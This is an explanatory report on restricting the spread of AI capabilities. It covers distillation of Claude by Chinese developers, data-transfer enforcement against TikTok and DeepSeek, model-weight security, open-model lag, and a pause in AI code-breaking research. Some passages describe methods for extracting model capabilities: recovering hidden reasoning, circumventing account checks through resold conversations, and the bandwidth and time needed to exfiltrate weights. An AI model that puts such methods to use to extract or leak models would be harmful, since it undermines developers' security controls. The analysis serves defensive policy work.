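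American companies had made their models harder to distil by late 2026, so events in that period offer a rough test. Z.AI's flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its November date partly because of the new safeguards, a source told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work, and it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

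These reports suggest that distillation has a real effect, but they rest on a few anonymous sources, and a delay of weeks or months is much shorter than one would expect if Chinese AI depended mainly on distillation. Interconnected, a technology blog, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. That seems the most plausible reading so far.

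### Defences and what they cost users

Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, tries to trace them to one organisation and bans them together. It shares warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and asks customers it suspects for identity documents. Honest customers who show some of these signs, such as a new company with heavy use and staff on a VPN, may have to prove who they are or lose access.

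Account checks can't stop a developer from buying other people's conversations. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of exchanges with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company. In both cases, many of the questions came from real users, so they would have looked much less like an extraction campaign. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route much harder to block than direct collection.

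Companies can also make each answer less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Chinese developers found ways to recover some of the hidden reasoning, so with Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts that connect their own software to Claude from changing earlier parts of a conversation. The summaries make it harder for users to check how Claude reached an answer, and the restriction on changes takes away a convenient way for some programmers to correct or shorten a long session.

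A more aggressive method is to alter the model's reasoning so that it is still readable but less useful for training another model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested this by having a model solve a problem properly and then rewrite its reasoning. Student models trained on the rewritten text did worse than those trained on the original. Asking the teacher model to produce flawed reasoning from the start had little effect, with students staying within 3% of their normal accuracy. But these tests measured the students straight after distillation. A real developer would go on to reinforcement learning, which can undo much of the damage, as the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* indicates.

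The American agencies recommend subtly altering answers for suspected distillers. This would be unfair to customers suspected by mistake. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of 10 million honest customers, 10,000 people would get worse answers without knowing why.

The surest defence is not to sell access. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. But by restricting access, the company gives up most of the customers who would pay for the model. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling programmers direct access to its models, because too much of the market depends on such access.

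One company's defences may only push rivals towards less protected models. Z.AI first tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. Moonshot similarly moved to Google and Meta. Keeping an ability from Chinese developers requires every company that sells a model with that ability to protect it about equally well.

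### What governments did in 2026

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of large-scale distillation in a memo described by ASIS International, a security industry association. By May a congressional committee had advanced a bill on distillation. Lambert warned that vague rules could do more harm to American academics and small companies, many of which build on Chinese open models, than to the Chinese developers.

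American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, although Reuters found no instruction to use American models in the government documents it reviewed. In September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

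Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that private defences will keep failing as long as the companies doing the distilling face no penalty. It proposes starting with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology, and adding financial sanctions if the companies do not stop. It recommends an exception for talks on AI safety and warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the United States had put no company on the list for distillation by mid-October.

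Z.AI's history suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would not be enough on its own. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Eighteen months later, according to Anthropic, Z.AI was sending Claude about 200,000 requests a day.

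## Rules that keep data inside a country

Requests to a foreign AI model send data out of the country, as with the surveillance records that Moonshot forwarded to Claude. Governments have written many rules to control such transfers, mostly to protect privacy or keep records away from foreign spies. They wrote few of these rules with AI in mind, but developers train models on data, so a country that kept enough of its data at home might slow a foreign developer down.

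### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule requires local storage. Since September 2015 Russia has required companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases in Russia, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to comply. India's central bank has required payment companies since 2018 to store their payment data only in India, which rules out keeping copies abroad. A law that requires a local copy but allows another to leave helps the local police but does not keep the data inside the country.

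The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, such as Japan and Britain. China is not one of them. A company sending data there can use standard contract clauses, but it must also verify that Chinese law and practice protect the data about as well as EU law does.

Under Chinese rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it can export "important data", or the personal data of more than a million people in a year. Smaller exports need a standard contract or certification, and the smallest need neither. Li (2025) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that officials have been loosening the system. A free-trade zone in Shanghai uses a "negative list" of data that need approval, and companies can export the rest without it, according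 to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025).

A US Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts access to bulk sensitive data by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Such data includes the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. The rule applies even if the names are removed or the data is encrypted. Data brokers may not sell such data to buyers in those countries. Companies must take specified security measures if they hire Chinese suppliers or staff who can see it.

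| Rule | Training data it could contain | Users' prompts it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Local storage | Company databases, if no copy may leave | Those that a service collects from residents, if it obeys |
| GDPR | Personal data, including names in text from the web | Those that can be linked to a person |
| Chinese review | "Important data" and very large sets of personal data | Those that a Chinese company sends abroad in large numbers |
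| US bulk-data rule | Sensitive records above the thresholds | Bulk records that a business gives a Chinese AI supplier, but rarely a person's own questions |

Data transfer rules do not fit chatbot prompts well. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, people who give their own data directly to a foreign company have not made a "transfer", because the rule applies when one organisation passes data to another. Regulators can still act against a chatbot whose operator passes prompts to suppliers. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because of unlawful transfers to China, and left the two companies to decide whether to block it.

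### Where tracking data go

The best measurements concern web tracking, the hidden requests that web pages send to advertisers and analytics companies. In *Tracing Cross Border Web Tracking*, Iordanou, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2018) gave a browser extension to 350 volunteers and recorded these requests for more than four months. They located the receiving servers, then extended the analysis to traffic from four European internet providers with over 60 million customers. Most of the flows crossed a national border, but about 85% of those from volunteers in the EU ended inside the EU. A standard commercial database of internet addresses would have placed most of those endpoints in North America, because such databases often list a server at its owner's headquarters.

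Privacy law probably had little to do with that 85%. The volunteers browsed before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and companies put servers near users because pages load faster. The figure also covers only the first server that receives the data. An advertiser can receive data in Frankfurt and copy them to California a second later, and outside measurements can't detect the copy.

Two studies looked for changes after the GDPR. Zhuo, Huffaker and colleagues (2021) compared the traffic-exchange agreements of European networks with those of networks in other rich countries from 2015 to 2019 and found no effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the first week but returned to the old level by the end of 2018. Neither study measured how much personal data left Europe, but they suggest that the law changed companies' paperwork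 more than the routes their data took. Local-storage laws are even harder to assess this way because a company can add a server in the country and still send data abroad as before.

### TikTok's transfers to China

Ireland's Data Protection Commission regulates TikTok for the whole EU because the company has its European base in Ireland. In September 2021, the commission opened an inquiry into whether European users' data was going to China. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes this as the first enforcement case about transfers by remote access instead of storage. TikTok said it kept the data in the United States and Singapore, but staff in China could open it remotely.

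On 2 May 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced that this access counted as a transfer and had broken the GDPR. It fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and another €45 million because the company's privacy policy had not named China or explained the remote access until December 2022. TikTok had six months to bring its processing into compliance or stop the transfers.

TikTok had to demonstrate that the data were safe from access by Chinese officials, and the commission did not have to show that any official had looked at them. TikTok's own assessment had found that China's counter-espionage, anti-terrorism and intelligence laws fall short of European standards. TikTok replied that these laws do not apply to data held abroad. Chinese law professors supported that view and an expert for the commission disputed it, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking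 China data access during appeal*. TikTok also gave evidence that no Chinese authority had ever asked for European data.

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had told the commission that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025, weeks before the announcement, it admitted that this was wrong. It had discovered in February that some data had been on Chinese servers, and it said it had since deleted them. For more than three years, a well-funded regulator had relied on the company's own account of where its data were. The decision therefore covers only remote access. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers* (2025) announced a second investigation, into the storage, and officials later inspected TikTok's offices.

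TikTok appealed. Its lawyer said the company had already lost €109 million and would lose billions if it had to suspend the transfers, according to Echo Live's *Court grants stay on suspension of TikTok data transfers to China*. In November 2025 the High Court put the suspension on hold because it judged that the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok would be almost impossible to quantify. RTÉ reported that the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026.

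On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings of both breaches but sent the orders back to the regulator. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions and had failed to say why Project Clover, the company's newer set of privacy measures, did not justify a milder order. Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026) notes that TikTok could meanwhile keep sending data to China.

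The court also upheld the regulator's right to impose a fine but left the amount for a later judgment, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Several news reports said incorrectly that it had upheld the €530 million fine itself. *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026) reported that in July the Irish court was waiting for guidance from the EU's highest court on how to interpret the law. Long waits are normal. Companies have paid barely €20 million, or 0.4%, of the about €4.5 billion in fines the Irish regulator has imposed, because a court must confirm each fine first. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) explains the process.

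### DeepSeek's transfers from South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission moved much faster. DeepSeek launched its chatbot there on 15 January 2025 and suspended new downloads a month later, after the commission began investigating. On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy.

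The most serious finding was that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, along with information about their devices and networks, to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to fix security weaknesses and improve the service. The commission replied that sending the prompts was unnecessary for those purposes, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the commission's estimate that the transfers may have affected 1.5 million users. DeepSeek had about 50,000 users a day for a month, and 50,000 × 30 is 1.5 million, so the estimate seems to count a daily user 30 times. The number of different people was probably much smaller.

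DeepSeek had also trained its models on users' prompts without letting them opt out. It added an opt-out in March, after the commission complained. DeepSeek had also claimed the right in its policy to record users' typing rhythms, but said it had never done so and had added the clause too early, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

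The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, establish a legal basis for future transfers and publish a policy in Korean. The recommendation would be equivalent to a binding order only if DeepSeek accepted it within ten days. DeepSeek accepted part of it and resumed downloads on 28 April (The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) credits the quick result to the commission's sustained engagement with the company.

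This worked well as privacy enforcement but did very little for containment, because the remedy for an undisclosed transfer was mainly to disclose it and get consent. Koreans could still type questions into a Chinese service, and deleting the prompts from Volcano's servers would not remove anything a model had already learned from them.

In another case, Kakao Pay, a payment service, sent customers' data to Alipay in China, which used the data to build a model that scored customers. South Korea's commission went further this time and ordered the destruction of the model itself. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* argues that such an order takes away the asset a developer hopes to earn money from, whereas European regulators have so far concentrated on the underlying data. Such an order would be much harder to enforce against a company with no Korean business to lose.

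### Where the data sit and who can reach them

TikTok stored European users' data in Singapore, but staff in China could still access it. An engineer with remote access to a database can read it, copy it or use it to train a model, wherever the servers are. Security controls can limit that access to certain people and records, or hide users' names, but that protection doesn't depend on where the data is stored.

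Laws can reach across borders in the same way. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin, and Microsoft refused. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the servers are abroad. Prosecutors still need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider can challenge it in court. But the GDPR generally recognises a foreign court's demand only if an international agreement supports it, so a provider in Europe could break one law by obeying the other.

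For a hospital in Munich that wants to run an AI model on patients' records, the building matters less than who operates it.

| Arrangement | Route by which a foreign government might reach the records |
|---|---|
| An American company's data centre in Frankfurt | An order to the company under the CLOUD Act |
| The same, but the hospital alone holds the encryption keys | The company can hand over only scrambled data, unless it can reach them while the model is running |
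| A German company's data centre using American software | Support staff or software updates, if these give the American supplier access |
| The hospital's own computers, cut off from the internet | Theft or spying |

German authorities could demand the records in all four cases. Governments can still get access to data that is stored locally, and the storage location mainly affects which government can do so most easily.

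### What a "sovereign cloud" can promise

American cloud companies sell products meant to solve this problem. In the most common type, the company still owns and runs the data centre but adds software controls that keep data in the country and limit who can see them. Microsoft also lets customers hold their own encryption keys outside its cloud. This protects stored files, but the protection is weaker for AI because a model has to work on readable text. Special processors can keep the data encrypted in memory and decrypt them only inside the chip, but then the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

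Microsoft and Amazon have promised in their contracts to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, and to compensate customers whose data they disclose in breach of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the controls do not remove American jurisdiction. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he added that this had not happened.

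Amazon has built a separate European cloud that is isolated from its global network. This protects against a failure or a careless employee elsewhere, but Amazon still owns the cloud, so an American court could rule that the parent company controls the data and order it to hand the data over. Having a local company run the cloud gives better protection against such orders, provided the American supplier cannot access the data. But the customer still depends on that supplier for updates.

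Nvidia's version looks stronger on this point. Its "AI factories" are complete computing centres, usually run by national telephone companies, and Nvidia promises that data will stay in the country, beyond the legal reach of foreign governments. A company that only sells the hardware does not normally hold the customer's data, so a court can demand little from it under the CLOUD Act. A country that buys one of these centres gains control of its data but still depends on the US government for its hardware, because American export controls apply to the chips. Those controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

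### Measured costs and claimed benefits

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of data by about 20% on average. This is good evidence because it comes from actual use, but it reflects the whole GDPR, including consent and deletion rights, so it cannot isolate the effect of the rules on transfers.

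Estimates for transfer restrictions themselves are rougher. Cory and Dascoli (2021), of the Washington think tank ITIF, calculated that each one-point rise in a country's score on an index of data restrictions cuts its total trade output by 7% over five years. Technology companies help fund ITIF. Countries that restrict data also often restrict trade in other ways, so those policies may account for part of the effect. Meinhardt and colleagues note that sovereign clouds are also more expensive and complicated to run than ordinary ones.

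Defenders of data rules say that people lose their legal rights once their records are in a country whose courts will not help them. They also make a security argument about bulk data. A foreign intelligence service could combine location records with health or financial records to find soldiers who visit a secret base, then pick out those with debts. A single file can do this damage, so citing the rules' average cost to trade is a poor answer to the security argument. But no one has published a convincing estimate of how many such harms the rules have prevented.

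Local storage can also make it easier for a government to watch its own people. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism and that domestic systems may be less secure than foreign ones. Their institute, Brookings, takes donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the warning about authoritarianism fits the Russian example, where the state requires local databases and presses companies to install interception equipment.

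### How much a developer would lose

Training a general language model takes an enormous amount of text, most of which is already public. FineWeb, a free collection of web pages, contains about 15 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in just over 13 hours. The GDPR applies to the names and other personal details in those pages, but a developer in Beijing or San Francisco can download a copy long before a European regulator opens an investigation.

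Foreign users' prompts add little to a developer's training data by volume. If each of DeepSeek's 50,000 daily Korean users had typed 2,000 tokens a day, a month of prompts would have come to 3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the FineWeb training dataset. Prompts are more useful than their volume suggests because they show which tasks people want done and where the model fails. A Chinese developer can learn most of this from its users in China, although it would learn less about Korean.

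Synthetic data, which a model or another program generates, can fill many of the remaining gaps. A developer can produce millions of maths problems or programming tasks, let its model attempt them and keep the answers that a program confirms are correct. For a general chatbot or a coding model, a data rule by itself would therefore probably delay a foreign developer very little, whereas chip shortages are a far bigger obstacle.

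Medicine and biology are different because no program can generate the true link between a gene and a disease in patients whom the developer has never seen. Suppose that 2,000 people in the EU have a rare disease and a foreign developer can get records for only 300 patients. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the foreign developer's estimates would have about √(2,000/300), or 2.6, times the error of those from a European developer with all 2,000 records. More computing power would not fix that, and finding more patients could take years. The same is true of location records, bank transactions and factory data that companies have never published, so the American rule's focus on genomes, health and location makes sense.

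Even here, a developer may not need to move the records. With permission, it could train a model on rented computers in the country where the records are and take home only the weights. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous depends on how easily someone could extract the data from it. If it counts as anonymous, the GDPR does not stop the weights from leaving. The American rule closes part of this gap. In one of its examples, an American subsidiary may not license a chatbot to its parent in a listed country because the chatbot can reproduce the bulk health records in its training data. But a model can learn to predict a disease from patient records without being able to reproduce any of them, and a rule that covers only models that can reproduce records would not stop that model from leaving.

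## Model weights and know-how: theft, release and rediscovery

A model trained on patient records, or on anything else, ends up as a file that fits on a portable drive. If each of a trillion weights takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, half the size of the two-byte version in the earlier examples. A line that carries one gigabit a second can send it abroad in

8 × 10^12 bits / 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

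or about 2.2 hours. A thief could have a complete copy by morning.

### Slowing the file down

A terabyte is small for a data centre but large compared with the text a model sends to its users. At 4 bytes per token, machines that generate a million tokens a second send out about 32 megabits of text a second. A developer can therefore cap outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights without disrupting service to customers.

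| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time at half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |

The last column matters because developers can often compress weights to half a byte each with little loss of quality.

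The cap has to leave room for legitimate traffic. If the machines send 32 megabits of answers a second and the cap allows 10% more, a thief using only the spare capacity would need about 29 days to send a terabyte, which gives the security staff time to notice. Models that produce video send out far more data, so their caps have to be looser.

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive that holds the weights out of the building. It also protects only the copies behind it. Developers usually keep several copies so that they can serve customers from different data centres and let researchers run experiments, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected one.

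Anthropic announced limits of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers.

### RAND's security levels and what followed

The American research organisation RAND had proposed a scale for such protections a year earlier. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop.

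| Level | Attackers | Example of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

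RAND's researchers thought companies would need years of investment and government help to reach the fifth security level. A state that wants to deny a frontier model to China or the United States needs at least the fourth, because it has to stop attacks by the rival's intelligence agencies.

American policy has since relied mostly on the companies to protect model weights. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that defence, intelligence and other agencies help developers guard against hackers and insiders.

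*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that developers still handle their own security. But VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of these models.

Companies acting in their own interest will probably spend less on security than the country would want. A developer has good reason to protect a model that was expensive to build, but it would bear only part of the harm if a hostile state used the model for weapons or hacking. Strict security also slows the developer's own researchers while its competitors keep working.

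### The case of Linwei Ding

One of the few cases to reach a verdict involved technical documents rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. He began stealing confidential information three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors said he took details of the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, including chip blueprints.

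In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as benefiting the People's Republic of China. But in August the trial judge threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft.

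The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions, each of which carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

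A cap on outgoing traffic would have done little against this theft. Ding took thousands of pages. If each page is 100 kilobytes, 2,000 pages come to 200 megabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send even under a limit of one megabit per second. Documents like these are less useful than weights to a buyer who lacks Google's chips and engineers, but they go out of date more slowly, because a good design for a training cluster can serve for several generations of models.

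The case also shows how slowly the law works. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, about two years after the thefts began, and he was sentenced two and a half years later. Prosecution may deter other employees, but it can't take information back from anyone who has already read it.

### Weights that anyone can download

Many developers give their weights away. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. The difference matters for containment because someone with only the weights can use the model and train it further, but cannot easily reproduce the developer's training process. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data as fully as the standard definition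 of open source requires.

A developer cannot recall open weights. It can change the licence for later versions, and a website can delete its copy, but neither step affects the files people already have. If a government later decides that a model is dangerous, it can punish people for using it within its borders, but it can do little about copies abroad.

Attempts to release weights to a limited group have sometimes failed quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights publicly, and Meta asked websites to remove them, but the copying continued. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. If a developer approves 1,000 researchers and each has a 0.5% chance of passing the weights on, a leak is almost certain.

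Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software. A ban on American releases would have left the strongest open models available, because Chinese companies make them. China could restrict its own releases, but that would not affect the models already in circulation.

### How far behind the open models are

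The usual way to measure the gap is to ask how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open one. If the open model scores *s*, and *T*(*s*) is the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least *s*, the lag on day *t* is

*L* = *t* − *T*(*s*).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best open model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the closed models.

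| Open-weight model | Lag on the day its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

Open models look much closer in a headline published on release day than in one published just before the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. If a new open leader appeared every 90 days, always 64 days behind, the lag would climb from 64 to 154 days before each new release and average 109.

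The lag also varies by ability. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised this result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October as a comparison with models from "6-7 months ago". If they counted back from October, the lag was about two months shorter when GLM-5.3's weights came out in August.

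Mozilla compared open and closed models by the length of task they can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimated that open models lagged by about 4.4 months. It also found that task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. For open models, task length was doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few strong closed releases could easily make that forecast wrong.

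Any single set of tests can mislead over long periods. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that each benchmark is useful only for comparing models from a particular era. Open and closed models may both score close to 100% on an old test, which hides any remaining gap. A new test may be so hard that all older models fail it, which also hides any gap between them.

The biggest omission is unreleased models. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, an outsider with Kimi K3.1 Pro in December was about five months behind Anthropic's researchers rather than three. Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released, so the lag between public releases doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' laboratories.

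A lag of a few months can still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which the same Anthropic researchers consider similarly good at building attacks. The restriction gave defenders a few months' head start, although they still had to fix the vulnerabilities they found.

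Short lags between closed and open models also reduce what a thief can gain. Someone who needed 93 days to extract a terabyte through a one-megabit-per-second limit might finish just as a free model of about the same quality appeared. Stealing weights makes the most sense when the model is unreleased or has an ability in which open models are further behind.

### Papers and people

A paper can describe a training method in a few pages, so the leading American AI companies now publish less about how they train their models.

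Secrecy did not protect one of OpenAI's most important methods for long. When the company released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and disclosed little about how it had trained o1 to reason. DeepSeek matched o1's performance 130 days later with R1, then published a detailed account of how it had trained R1. Within days, a small team at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle, using a small model and about $30 worth of compute. This let other researchers see for themselves that the method worked, though the result was far from a copy of R1.

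Papers rarely include everything that people who have trained large models know, though, such as which experiments failed and how to tell early that a run is going wrong. When they change employers, much of that experience goes with them. Trade-secret law can stop them from taking files or revealing particular secrets, but not from using their general skills. California, home to most of the leading American developers, also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

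The United States has gained more from this movement than it has lost. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, tracked researchers with papers accepted at a leading AI conference. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* estimated that 47% of the top fifth of researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there. That 28% was up from 11% in 2019, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42% over the same period. These figures cover people who publish at conferences, so they may miss engineers whose companies keep their work secret.

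China's developers also depend less on returning experts than these flows might suggest. Zegart and Johnston studied the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025). More than half had never left China for study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, many of them for only a year. Barring Chinese students from American universities would have left most of this team in place, and it would have deprived American laboratories of many of the students who stayed in the United States.

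An older case shows that expelling a scientist can backfire. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government accused him of communist sympathies in 1950, restricted his movements for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile programme.

### Finding the same thing independently

A rival may also make the same discovery without stealing or hiring anyone. Cryptography has well-documented examples because governments kept important results secret and later admitted it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now called RSA. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman discovered it independently in the United States in 1977, and GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997. By 1974, IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis,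 a powerful way of attacking ciphers, which academics rediscovered in the late 1980s. Secrecy preserved a lead of about four years in the first case and about fifteen in the second.

Rediscovery becomes more likely as more groups work on a problem. If each has a 10% chance of solving it in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five independent groups and 88% with twenty. AI can increase the number of groups by letting people without a large research team attempt the problem, and it can raise each group's chance by helping experts work faster. Groups that use similar models are not fully independent, but if a problem has become easy for one of them, it has probably become easier for the others.

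### The pause in cryptography research

The most recent example began in the summer of 2026. According to VandeHei, at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and another federal agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

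Anthropic had already published similar research in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The newer findings concerned cryptography that protects the internet, so publishing the details could have helped attackers before defenders had time to replace it.

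On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had "separately found" weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not say whether they had found the same ones. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They also reported restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards against customers developing new attacks.

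The companies did not mention a pause in that statement. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who said all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that all three companies had complied.

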